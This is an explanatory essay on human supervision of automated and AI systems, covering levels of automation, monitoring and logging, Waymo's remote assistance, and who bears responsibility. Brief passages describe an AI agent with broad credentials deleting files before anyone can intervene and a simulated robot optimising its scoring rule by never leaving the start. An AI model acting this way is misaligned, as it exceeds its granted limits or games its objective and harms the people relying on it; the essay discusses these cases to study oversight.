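# Human control of highly automated AI systems: responsibility, supervision and what control panels should show

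## Automation, autonomy and supervision: the basic ideas

Human control of automated systems is a field that draws on engineering, psychology and, increasingly, law. It covers machines that do work people used to do, and the people who set the machines' goals, watch them and answer for the results. Its cases include aircraft, chemical plants and undersea vehicles and, more recently, driverless taxis and software agents.

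A household thermostat shows the basic pattern. The resident reads the room temperature and the current setting, then turns the setting up. The heating comes on with a click or a light, which confirms that the command arrived. The thermostat then compares the temperature with the setting and switches the heating on and off for days without anyone watching. The resident can change the setting or shut the heating off at any time. A person sets a goal, a machine acts on it automatically, feedback shows what the machine is doing, and the person can override it.

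A lift follows the same pattern with more machinery. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) describes how the passenger presses a button, the button lights up, a display counts the floors, a tone sounds and the doors open. Lifts once had human operators, but now software makes sure that the doors open only at a floor and spreads several cars around the building according to the time of day. The same lift also gives different people different amounts of control. Ordinary passengers choose a floor and little else, while firefighters and moving crews have override controls.

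### What the words mean

Automation is the use of a machine to carry out all or part of a task that a person did or could do. *Automation*, a textbook chapter (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), gives the standard definition in nearly these terms. Cars have several kinds of automation, and each leaves the driver something different to do. Power steering adds force to the driver's own movement, an automatic gearbox takes over gear changes entirely, and a parking assistant steers and sets the speed while the driver keeps some use of the brake.

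In supervisory control, people set goals and limits, watch, and step in, while a computer does the moment-to-moment work. A machine controlled this way has supervisory autonomy (sometimes called "supervised autonomy"), which means it acts by itself within those limits. Full autonomy means choosing and acting with no human supervision at any level. People disagree about whether any machine has it.

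The word "autonomy" is ambiguous, partly because it covers two properties that a machine can have to different degrees. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine can do a task without help, and self-directedness is how far people allow it to act without outside control. A car may be able to park itself perfectly but move only while the driver holds down a button, because the manufacturer decided so. That car is high in self-sufficiency and low in self-directedness. A land mine is low in self-sufficiency, because it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, but high in self-directedness, because it goes off without anyone's permission.

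The common terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in supervising an automatic system. Any automatic control works as a loop in which the machine senses something, selects an action, acts, and senses the result. A person is in the loop when it cannot finish without them, as when software waits for someone to approve a payment. A person is on the loop when it runs by itself while they watch and can intervene. The terms mean little unless the function is specified, because one person can have different roles for different functions. For example, the pilot of a remotely operated aircraft can be in the loop for releasing a weapon and on the loop for navigation at the same time.

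The developer builds the system. The owner puts it to use and decides what it is used for. The operator watches and directs it through a control panel while it runs. The panel may be anything from a lift's two buttons to a wall of screens. The developer and owner together set the operating limits, which are the conditions and actions for which the system is designed and authorised.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels

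Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the idea of supervisory control in the 1970s, with undersea work as one of its main applications. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then modelled the human operator as one component in a closed control system. In the third phase, which includes supervisory control, they used computers to help operators make and carry out decisions.

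The case for supervisory control was unusually clear in undersea work. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became lethal, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. Nobody could build a robot that could do one-off seabed jobs unaided. The remaining option was a teleoperator, a vehicle with sensors and a mechanical arm that a person steers from a distance, but steering an arm by hand through murky video and a delayed signal is slow and clumsy. Sheridan and his colleagues proposed to leave the planning and hard judgements to the person and give a computer on the vehicle control for short periods under restricted conditions. This also eased the problem of delay, because the computer makes the fast corrections on the vehicle. A slow link then only holds up the operator's next instruction and does not make the arm unstable.

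SUPERMAN, a thesis project at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Lab, shows how this worked. To have the arm remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided it to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered a short list of commands. The computer would then grip the nut, turn it half a revolution and pull. If the arm met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm moved back, let go and began again. Otherwise the nut was free and the routine ended. The operator could save the routine, join it to another that dropped the nut in a box, and run both with one button.

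The operator took over by pulling on the hand controller or pressing stop. Handing control back to a person takes design work, even for a simple task with a nut and a bolt. In this case, the hand controller and the remote arm were in different positions by the time the operator took over, and their positions had to match again before manual control could resume.

The same research programme produced the most widely quoted scale in the field. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control remote vehicles at different degrees of automation and set out ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The right-hand column below shows what the person loses at each step.

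| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few options | Choosing from the short list and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Suggests an option and carries it out after approval | Approval |
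| 6 | Acts unless someone objects in time | A veto with a time limit |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | News of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | The chance to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its program calls for a report | Whatever those reports contain |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Level 5 is the clearest example of a person in the loop, and level 6 of a person on the loop. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme by separating four kinds of work a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a high level of automation for one and a low level for another. To illustrate choosing an action, Hornbæk and colleagues use the example of an aircraft about to hit the ground. A warning that recommends a manoeuvre,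 which the pilot may ignore, is at level 4. A system that takes control if the pilot fails to act is somewhere between levels 5 and 8, depending on how long it waits and what it tells the pilot.

### Why one scale makes automation look like a loss of control

Each step down the right-hand column of the table takes something from the person: first the choice, then the approval, then the veto, and finally the information. The scale has no row for a machine that does more of the work and leaves the person with more say over the outcome, and Shneiderman objects to this omission. He argues that designers who think in terms of a single scale believe they must pick a point on it and give up some human control for each gain in automation. He admits that his own textbook repeated the idea, and he also finds it in the six levels of driving automation published by SAE, the automotive engineers' society,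 which run from no automation to full autonomy.

The thermostat is hard to place on the scale. It switches the heating on without anyone's approval and usually without notifying anyone, which suggests level 7 or 8. Yet the resident decides how warm the room will be, with less effort and more precision than someone feeding a coal fire.

Part of this disagreement is about what "control" means. The trade-off is real for any single decision, since the heating either waits for the resident's approval or does not. The scale misleads when people use it to rate a whole system, because a person can give up thousands of small decisions and gain more control over the result. Sheridan seems to have seen this danger, remarking in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

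### Monitoring, control and logging

In an earlier two-page opinion column on human responsibility for autonomous agents, published in 2007, Shneiderman worried that designers who call a system "autonomous" may assume it is highly reliable, and so give operators less feedback, make it harder to intervene, and neglect to record what the system did. His three requirements address these three problems.

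Monitoring means that operators can see the system's current state and activities. Battery charge, location and the last few actions are easy to show, but other information needs elaborate graphics. His example of success is the software that network administrators use to spot intruders. He expected new systems to need close monitoring and thought that it could decrease as trust grew. That last point is contentious, because people who trust a machine may stop checking it before it has proved reliable.

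He used "control" to mean a range of interventions. The simplest is a shutdown command, which is all a stop button provides. Others change the schedule or, most drastically, the goal itself, which may force the system to rebuild its plans. To intervene well, an operator needs situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The operator also needs a good idea of what effects the intervention will have.

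Logging produces an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what the system and its operators did. Shneiderman's model for this was the flight data recorder. Operators can use the trail to review a single run, maintenance staff can trace the cause of a malfunction, and developers can compare hundreds of sessions to look for improvements.

The column argues from examples and reports no experiment. Its best example is the airbag. By the estimates it quotes, early airbags saved 1,500 to 2,500 lives a year in the United States, but they may also have killed 25 to 50 children a year by inflating in low-speed crashes. Manufacturers improved the design and let drivers change the settings when a child sat in the passenger seat. Nobody can supervise an airbag during a crash. People found the fault by studying records of many crashes, and drivers changed the settings before setting off.

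### The two-dimensional framework

The 2007 column already held that designers should usually preserve human control while they raise the level of automation. Thirteen years later Shneiderman turned this into a diagram. One axis runs from low to high automation and the other from low to high human control, so that a design can score high on both. Each of the four quadrants has its own typical inhabitants:

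- High automation with high human control: the camera in a mobile phone. It sets focus and exposure by itself and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user sees a live preview. If the camera focuses on a bush in front of the person, the user can touch the face on the screen to correct it.
- High automation with low human control: the airbag, which has to act faster than any person could.
- Low automation with high human control: the piano, where the player wants to do the work and would gain nothing from handing it over.
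- Low automation with low human control: the mousetrap.

Shneiderman often recommends the first quadrant. He accepts low human control when a task is well understood and predictable, or when there is no time to intervene, provided that developers test the design extensively and keep monitoring how it performs in use. For complex tasks in changing surroundings, he recommends high levels of both human control and automation. He also uses the diagram to compare different designs for a single product, such as a hospital pain pump.

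He also marks two danger zones at the outer edges. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It depended on a single sensor, and its designers believed that it could not fail. The manual did not mention it, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. The opposite danger is excessive human control, where a design lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple block would have prevented. Aircraft prevent one such mistake with an interlock, which blocks an action unless set conditions hold. Pilots can engage reverse thrust only when a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

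*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, restates the framework and calls the two faults over-automation and over-control. But it applies those names to any combination of high automation with low human control, or the reverse. By that definition the airbag and the piano are failures, whereas Shneiderman considers both sound designs and warns only against the extremes.

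Shneiderman's framework establishes that high automation and high control can coexist, because phone cameras combine them. He also makes the larger claim that designs of this kind will dramatically increase human performance. He supports this claim with descriptions of good products but reports no comparison between designs, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis for now.

### The Defense Science Board's objection

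*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had made a more radical criticism, recommending that the US Department of Defense abandon "levels of autonomy" altogether. The report came from the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, whose task force on unmanned vehicles had reviewed many of the studies of these levels that the department had paid for.

The task force attributed part of the trouble to a misreading of Sheridan's levels. The levels were meant to describe how a person and a machine are sharing the work at a given moment. Planners had treated them as a scale on which a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission and engineers make progress by reaching the next. During a real mission, many functions run at once, and each can have its own division of labour, which may change between take-off, cruise and landing. A vehicle can therefore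 be at several levels at the same time, so a single number cannot describe the whole vehicle.

The Defense Science Board task force also thought that the ladder did practical damage. Programme managers who aim for a level ask what the computer should do next, when they ought to ask what the person and the computer can achieve together. The task force blamed this habit for brittle designs that failed in unforeseen conditions, for extra staff brought in to fill the gaps, and for neglect of the displays that show operators whether the system is still following the mission's priorities. These are the conclusions of an expert panel that had seen the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions. The panel did not measure how much of the damage came from the levels, and it acknowledged another possible cause, which was that the services had rushed many of these vehicles into war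 without proper preparation.

The board proposed asking three questions about any design instead of assigning it a level. Which functions belong to the computer and which to a person, at each rank from vehicle operator to mission commander? How does that division change during the mission? What trade-offs does the design make? For example, an algorithm that finds the best route under expected conditions may perform poorly in unexpected ones.

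The board's argument also applies to Shneiderman's diagram, which came eight years later. The diagram can represent a drone that lands itself, follows a planned route and leaves an analyst to interpret its pictures, but each of these three functions needs its own point.

Measuring control and autonomy is the harder problem. Near the end of his paper, Shneiderman names objective measures of both, tied to different kinds of task, as an important direction for research, conceding that his framework does not yet have them. His lift example shows the difficulty. He presents the lift as combining high automation with appropriate human control, and elsewhere cites lift shafts as the kind of standardised setting in which a task can pass to greater computer control. A passenger can choose any floor but cannot influence how the car gets there, which might count as a great deal of control or very little.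 Two assessors could therefore put the same lift in different quadrants, and the framework has no test to settle which of them is right.

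## Finding the people behind a machine called autonomous

The bottom row of Sheridan and Verplank's table describes a computer that decides and acts without regard to anyone. In 2012 the Defense Science Board's task force told commanders that no such system exists, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers or sailors. This is easy to agree with, partly because it can mean several things: that no machine is competent in every situation, that every machine acts within limits its designers set, or that people supervise every machine at some level. The evidence for these claims differs considerably, and showing that a machine has limits does not show that anyone is watching it.

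### Competence, designed limits and supervision

The argument about competence comes from *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which took the board's report as its starting point. Engineers design every machine for particular tasks and conditions, and it becomes unreliable near the limits of those conditions. A thermostat that works in a living room would be no use as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. The same is true of people. A Navy SEAL looks highly autonomous, but he depends on his team, and the team depends on the rest of the Navy. This is hard to dispute, since nobody can name a machine that can do everything. But the argument only gives people a reason to supervise machines and isn't evidence that they do.

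The board's task force wrote that an autonomous system's software embodies the limits its designers placed on the decisions they delegated to it. The task force relied on Herbert Simon's principle of bounded rationality, which holds that a program's actions depend on the information it has, the time available for computing and the limits of its algorithms. It concluded from this that the designers fix how independent the machine can be.

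That conclusion goes further than the principle allows. Every program has bounds in Simon's sense, even when its designers have no idea where they are. Designers set some of these bounds and find out about others. An engineer who caps a vehicle's speed has chosen an operating limit and can write it down. If the vehicle's cameras cannot pick out a cyclist in low sun, that is also a bound, but nobody chose it, and perhaps nobody knows about it until there is a crash. Learning makes a machine's bounds harder to know. In its later study of autonomy, the Defense Science Board (2016) warned that machines that learn in service will change in ways their earlier tests did not cover.

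The 2012 task force stated both that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level" and that humans supervise all systems "to some degree". When Bradshaw and colleagues quoted the second statement, they wrote "machines" instead of "systems". The slip matters because the task force regarded every autonomous system as a person and a machine working together. A system therefore includes a person almost by definition, whereas a single abandoned machine would refute a claim about all machines.

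The board's arguments for supervision are also weaker than its confident wording suggests. In 2016 it reasoned that every military act must conform to policy, so "in some sense" no behaviour is completely autonomous. But this describes what commanders ought to ensure. A machine that escapes their control breaks the policy and is still unsupervised. The three documents are not independent findings either. The 2016 study cites Bradshaw and colleagues for its statement that no machine and no person is truly autonomous. They cite the 2012 report, which draws on earlier work by David Woods, one of the essay's four authors.

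The best evidence is historical and comes from David Mindell, an MIT engineer and historian who worked on undersea robots for 25 years and also flies aircraft. *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) examines the most advanced robots in the deep ocean, the high atmosphere and space, and Mindell summarised its case in an MIT News interview, *Robots and us*. Engineers had long expected submersibles to become fully automatic, but as communications improved, the vehicles worked better when they had even a little contact with people. Early plans for the Apollo moon missions treated the astronauts as passengers, but they ended up flying the landings, using a computer that gave them finer control. Airliners can land themselves in some conditions, yet pilots constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers. People had promised full automation in each of these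 fields, but the best machines still had a driver or pilot somewhere in the network.

Mindell's cases have features that favour his conclusion. Dives and moon landings are expensive, no two are quite alike, and skilled people are already on board or connected remotely. Lifts, by contrast, lost their operators altogether. Mindell also predicted from his cases that the fully driverless car Google was then developing would not be the most successful kind, partly because people would not want to hand over driving to "a big, opaque corporation". By February 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, was selling more than 400,000 rides a week in cars with nobody at the wheel. So far his forecast looks wrong, but his observation that people remain somewhere in the network has held up better, as Waymo's own staffing figures show.

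### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

The distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness, or what a machine can do alone and what people let it do alone, also comes from Bradshaw and colleagues. It is their answer to the first of seven beliefs that they regard as myths:

1. Autonomy is a single property.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning development.
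3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. Autonomous systems really are autonomous.
5. Once a machine is fully autonomous, people no longer need to work with it.
6. A more autonomous machine simply replaces people or multiplies what they can do.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

The objections to the last three are the most useful in practice. Someone who buys a robot for a household job must still set its goals, check its progress and rescue it when it gets stuck. This work needs different skills from doing the job by hand, and it does not always need fewer people. Bradshaw and colleagues also cite the "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use any improvement to do more work at a faster pace, so the load on people does not fall as planned. They support these points with examples and a summary of earlier research, but give no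 figures. They concede that some factory jobs justify keeping human involvement to a minimum, and that full autonomy is "barely possible" rather than impossible. People who quote the essay tend to omit both concessions.

Problems start when the two properties do not match. People over-trust a machine when they let it act more freely than its competence justifies, and under-rely on it when they hold it back from a job it could do. The essay's example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than NASA permitted. A large team of engineers directed them in detail because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. Whether this was an error is debatable, since nobody could have driven out to free a stuck rover. Calling it under-reliance assumes that the engineers should have known how reliable the rovers were before anyone had tried them on Mars.

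Even a good match can go wrong if people cannot follow what the machine is doing. Woods uses the term "strong silent automation" for a capable machine that does not show its operators what it is doing, why, or when it will finish.

To judge over-trust, somebody has to measure self-sufficiency, and Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, propose a way. They take all the courses of events that a robot's program can produce, from every possible starting state, within a set time. They call this its behaviour potential (BP). The courses that reach the goal are its success potential (SP). The measure they call fulfilment is the ratio of the two:

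fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

A score of 1 means that the robot always succeeds by itself, and a lower score means that it needs more help. A thermostat can score 1 at the very narrow task of keeping a room cool, provided the air conditioner can cool the room from any likely temperature within the time allowed.

Goodrich and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a 17-by-17 grid to reach the far corner. In the difficult version, 60% of its moves went in a direction it had not chosen. It lost points for hitting a wall, and the way to the goal led through narrow passages. Under those conditions, the best strategy by the robot's scoring rule was to stay near the start. The program was doing what its designers had asked, so only somebody outside it could have noticed that the robot was not getting anywhere.

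The score depends heavily on which starting states count. Goodrich and colleagues note that a ground robot that starts by falling out of an aeroplane will fail, but nobody would count that failure against it. The owner can therefore raise self-sufficiency without changing the machine, by limiting the states it starts from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips and needs rescuing on 80 of them, 60 of which are among its 100 trips in snow. Its fulfilment is 0.92. If the owner keeps it indoors when it snows, it fails on 20 trips out of 900 and the score rises to about 0.98. The robot is no better than before, and the score rose because a person decides each morning whether to send it out. That person is easy to overlook when someone later praises the robot for working alone.

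### The case for taking people out

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study was more favourable to autonomy than the 2012 report, and urged the Department of Defense to adopt it faster. It defined an autonomous system as one that can put together different courses of action and choose among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation, whereas a system that follows fixed rules is only automated. The definition depends on how the machine reaches a decision, not on whether anyone supervises it, so a drone under constant supervision could qualify and an airbag that inflates unsupervised does not. The board also described autonomy as the result of someone delegating a decision within specific boundaries, so the two reports disagree less than their tone suggests.

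Speed is the clearest reason to remove people from a process. The study cites the American payment card industry, whose software checks more than 1,200 transactions a second and identifies fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds. No one could approve payments at that rate. Distance can also make human control too slow. NASA developed its Remote Agent software for spacecraft so far away that a problem could become serious before a command from Earth arrived.

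The argument that autonomy saves money is more mixed. Salaries are the largest expense in most operations that combine people and machines, and the US Navy once hoped that more capable machines would let it sail large ships with smaller crews. Bradshaw and colleagues call that hope shortsighted. The 2012 task force's complaint that brittle drones needed extra staff supports their view.

People also make mistakes that machines do not. The strongest figures for this come from Waymo's reply to a US senator's questions (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). By the company's own comparison, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas over the first 127 million miles without a human driver. Even a much smaller advantage would be a good reason to keep people from steering.

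All of these are reasons to remove people from particular decisions, usually fast or repetitive ones. They don't support the idea that nobody should choose the goal or look at the results.

### Machines that nobody can interrupt

Airbags and pacemakers are hard cases for the claim that people supervise every machine. An airbag inflates before anyone could intervene. A pacemaker senses the heart's rhythm and sends a pulse when the heart misses a beat, without a doctor's approval. But a cardiologist chooses the pacemaker's settings, and clinic staff later read its stored record, adjust it and check the battery. Engineers test airbags before sale and study crash records afterwards. If this counts as supervision, it can happen entirely before and after the machine acts.

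This definition is so broad that it excludes almost nothing. For example, an army may have laid a land mine decades ago and lost track of it. Its designers chose the weight that sets it off, and a soldier chose where to put it, but today nobody watches it, nobody can switch it off from a distance, and perhaps nobody alive knows where it is. If the mine has no supervision, the universal claim is false. If the soldier's decision still counts as supervision, the claim is true of anything a person ever switched on, and is therefore no use to a safety engineer.

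AI agents are software built on AI models that carry out many steps and use tools to reach a goal. Some work for hours without anyone watching. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed the research on them and found better evidence for the growing range of actions agents can take than for anyone's ability to check and correct the results. They warn against misreading the time horizon, a popular measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. It does not show how long people can safely leave an agent alone, because the test tasks are tidier than real work, a success rate of one in two is too low for many uses, and human working time measures a task's difficulty.

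Like an airbag, an agent running overnight acts with nobody there to stop it. But an airbag inflates once, in a way that engineers have tested many times, while the agent may choose actions that nobody foresaw and can build on an early mistake for hours. Tests beforehand and records afterwards are therefore weaker protection for the agent than for the airbag. How much weaker depends largely on the agent's permissions, which are often controlled by someone other than the person who gave it the task. As Zhu and Cai observe, a weak AI model can have broad credentials, which is a clear case of over-trust.

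They also caution against treating every human intervention as proof that the system isn't really an agent, and against the opposite mistake of treating a takeover button as proof of control. A button doesn't help if the person who could press it is asleep, or learns of the problem after the agent has deleted the files.

So "supervised at some level" is true mainly because it claims so little, and the land mine suggests that even so it is not always true. We can still make the more modest claim that somebody chose the machine's task and put it to work, sometimes very indirectly, and that there are situations it cannot handle. Whether anyone will notice when such a situation arises, and can act before the harm is done, differs between machines, and often between functions of the same machine, so it has to be checked each time.

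### Five questions to ask

Mindell's finding that there is usually a person somewhere in the network suggests how to do the checking, which is to go and look for them. Five questions cover most of it:

- Who sets the goal? This may be several people, such as a customer who places an order and a manager who decides which orders to accept.
- Who sets the limits? The answer should separate the limits that someone chose from those that people discovered through failures.
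- Who watches? It matters whether they watch continuously, look when the machine alerts them, or read the records later.
- Who can stop it, and how quickly compared with the harm they would need to prevent?
- Who repairs it, and how do they learn that something is broken?

These five questions are best asked about each function separately, since "the operator" may supervise one function and have no influence on another. "Nobody" is an acceptable answer to some of them. Nobody can stop an airbag, for example, but that is tolerable because the questions about limits and repair have good answers. A machine for which the answer to all five is "nobody", such as a forgotten land mine, is not acceptable.

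The person who can stop a machine may not be the person who is legally responsible for it.

### A driverless taxi service

Waymo is a good case because in 2026 the US Senate pressed it for details that driverless-car companies rarely give. The company had openly discussed its remote staff in a May 2024 blog post, quoted in NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines*, which compared the arrangement to phoning a friend. The workers' location was less well known. At a hearing on 4 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, where they were. Peña said that some were in the Philippines, but he had no precise figures, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help* (2026). Waymo gave the figures in a letter to Markey dated 17 February.

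The passenger sets the goal of each trip by choosing a destination. Waymo sets the wider goals, such as which cities to serve and how many cars to run there. As developer and owner, it also sets most of the limits on what the cars can do. The cars keep to posted speed limits, and Waymo checks with each software release that they reject unsafe suggestions from staff.

The question of who watches has a surprising answer, which is that nobody does so continuously. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight all the way, while its own remote staff only respond to requests. When the driving software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of agents. One of them answers, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. Meanwhile the software keeps driving, and it resolves most of its questions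 before the answer arrives. The letter to the Office of Senator Markey describes several groups of workers:

| Group | Where they work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance agents | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Answer the software's questions, check whether a car is occupied or dirty, suggest a path around an obstacle |
| Event Response Team, the most senior agents | United States only | Deal with collisions, police and riders, arrange towing, collect data for regulators |
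| Local staff | The cities served | Repair, charge and prepare the cars, guard and run the depots |

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the United States, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The total workforce must be larger, because keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or a little over four people working 40 hours each. At that rate, 70 posts imply about 300 employees. This is a rough estimate, and Waymo has not given a total.

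The ratio does show that seventy people could not be secretly driving thousands of cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) nevertheless argues that frequent help from people would undermine the companies' claims to autonomy. None of the seven companies it covers would disclose how often remote staff step in. This gap is important because requests for help per mile would be the nearest public equivalent to Goodrich and colleagues' measure of self-sufficiency. Waymo replied that the raw number means little because its cars often request help when they could have carried on alone. That objection is reasonable, but it does not explain why the company could not publish the share of requests in which the car needed the answer.

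Who can stop the car depends on how much time there is. Waymo says that remote requests are not meant to help avoid collisions, which the software handles, so in the last second before a crash the car acts without human help. If the car loses its connection, the software is supposed to find a safe place to pull over. Waymo's Event Response Team has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company says nobody has used it outside training. Other companies allow more remote driving. Tesla, for example, told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

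Remote staff help deal with collisions after they happen. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a student, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

Another case that month makes "advice, not control" look less reassuring. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent, again in Novi, answered no. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there were no crashes.

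Waymo's main safeguard against bad advice is that the software can reject it. This makes sense for a suggested path, because the software can compare the path with what the car's sensors detect and wait if a cyclist is coming. It works less well for a question like the one in Austin. The software may have sent the question because the sensor data was ambiguous, which would leave it little to check the answer against. In practice, the agent's one-word answer decided what the car did, even though the agent never steered it.

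Markey's staff cited the same incident and asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had contributed. The agent was in Michigan, so the case is poor evidence for their worries about overseas staff. Their concern about delay also applies more strongly to remote driving than to advising a stationary car. Signals between Waymo's cars and its staff typically take 150 milliseconds each way for American centres and 250 for those abroad. The report acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous.

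Repair also involves people outside Waymo. The company's mechanics look after the cars, but the school bus problem was in the software, and outsiders helped to expose it. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025. By then, Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes that school year. More incidents followed in January, so the recall had not fully fixed the problem, and Austin's school district kept reporting them. The district's staff have no control panel and no say over Waymo's software, but they should be counted among the people who watch these cars.

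## Settling who is responsible for what the system does

When the Waymo car in Austin drove past a stopped school bus, the software, the remote agent in Michigan and the company that designed the process all contributed. "Who was responsible?" could mean at least three different questions here, and they have different answers. A short argument does rule out one answer to most of them, namely the car:

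1. Nobody can hold a machine to account.
2. Whatever authority a machine has to act, people delegated to it.
3. Delegating authority does not transfer responsibility.

It follows that responsibility for what a machine does stays with people and their organisations.

Holding someone to account means demanding an explanation, making them put things right, and punishing them if they refuse. An AI model can write an apology, but it has no assets to pay compensation with and loses nothing when a court rules against its owner. The law firm Baker Botts traces the point that computers cannot be held accountable to IBM, which concluded in 1979 that they should therefore never make management decisions. Computers now make many such decisions, and Baker Botts concludes that the people who built, modified or deployed them must be held accountable instead.

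Companies are a difficult case for step 1, because they have no feelings either, yet courts often fine them. A legislature could give machines a similar legal status, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this for the most advanced robots. But a company has assets, and directors who can go to prison. Someone would have to give a robot money before anyone could sue it, so people would still pay.

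Step 2 claims only that somebody chose the machine's task and put it to work, which holds even for a land mine. The claim is weaker when one company's AI agent passes part of a job to another company's agent, since perhaps nobody decided that the second agent should do that part.

Step 3 depends on step 1, because step 3 is only partly true when the delegate is a person. A hospital manager who gives an operation to a qualified surgeon is not to blame if the surgeon's hand slips. The surgeon takes on their own responsibility, and the hospital may also have to pay. A machine takes on no responsibility, so when the delegate is a machine, nobody below the manager is responsible.

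Some writing about AI agents blurs who is responsible. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, describe a stage at which people and AI "share responsibility" for decisions and tasks. That is fine if it means dividing up the work, but if it means dividing up who answers for the result, nobody answers for the machine's share. They also call for human review and for records that attribute each decision, so they probably mean something closer to the first. Even so, a contract that used their wording would leave it unclear who answers for the result.

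The argument is sound, and I think most lawyers would agree, but it shows only that if anyone is responsible, it is a person or an organisation. It doesn't establish that someone is always responsible or that the blame will reach the right person, though people often want it to.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and having to pay

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, so machines and storms can have it as well as people. Both the remote agent in Michigan and the software were causally responsible.

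Moral responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame. Philosophers usually set two conditions: the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing, and they had enough control to do otherwise. Whether an operator meets these conditions depends on what the screen showed, how much time they had and what their training covered. For example, an operator who sees a clear picture of flashing red lights is more likely to meet the first condition than one who sees a dark blur.

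Legal responsibility is what the law imposes on a person or company, such as a criminal conviction, a duty to supervise or a duty to pay. The duty to pay is called liability, and it does not always fall on whoever is to blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution must still compensate someone injured by its defective product. An engineer who ignored a warning may deserve most of the blame while their employer pays all the compensation.

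This is convenient for anyone setting up a system, because they can decide in advance who will pay without first working out who would deserve blame, which is harder.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that for some machines, the question of who is responsible has no answer. We blame manufacturers and operators because they could predict and control what a machine would do. But a machine that keeps learning while in use follows rules that came from its own experience, which nobody wrote and perhaps nobody can read. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted a harmful act, it would be unjust to blame either of them, and there is no one else to blame.

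Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose its targets badly. The commander who sent it had no control over its choice. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. The owner of any machine can also choose not to use it, although people who discuss the responsibility gap tend to overlook this option and look for someone to hold responsible.

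Both arguments depend on the claim that nobody could have foreseen the act, but people can be at fault without foreseeing the details. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open is at fault even though he cannot know whom it will bite. Similarly, a company may know that its AI agent sometimes does unexpected things and still give it permission to delete customers' files. The company could not have predicted which files the agent would delete, but it chose to take the risk.

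This reply does not cover every case. If the developer tested thoroughly, the owner set sensible limits, the operator was paying attention, and the machine still did harm of a kind nobody had seen before, then probably nobody is to blame. Learning machines did not create this problem, since some bridges fell down for reasons no engineer of the day understood, but they may make it more common. Excusing unforeseen harm also discourages testing, because a developer that never looks for dangerous behaviour can truthfully say that it did not foresee any. The condition therefore has to include what the developer should have known, and somebody has to decide how much testing that requires.

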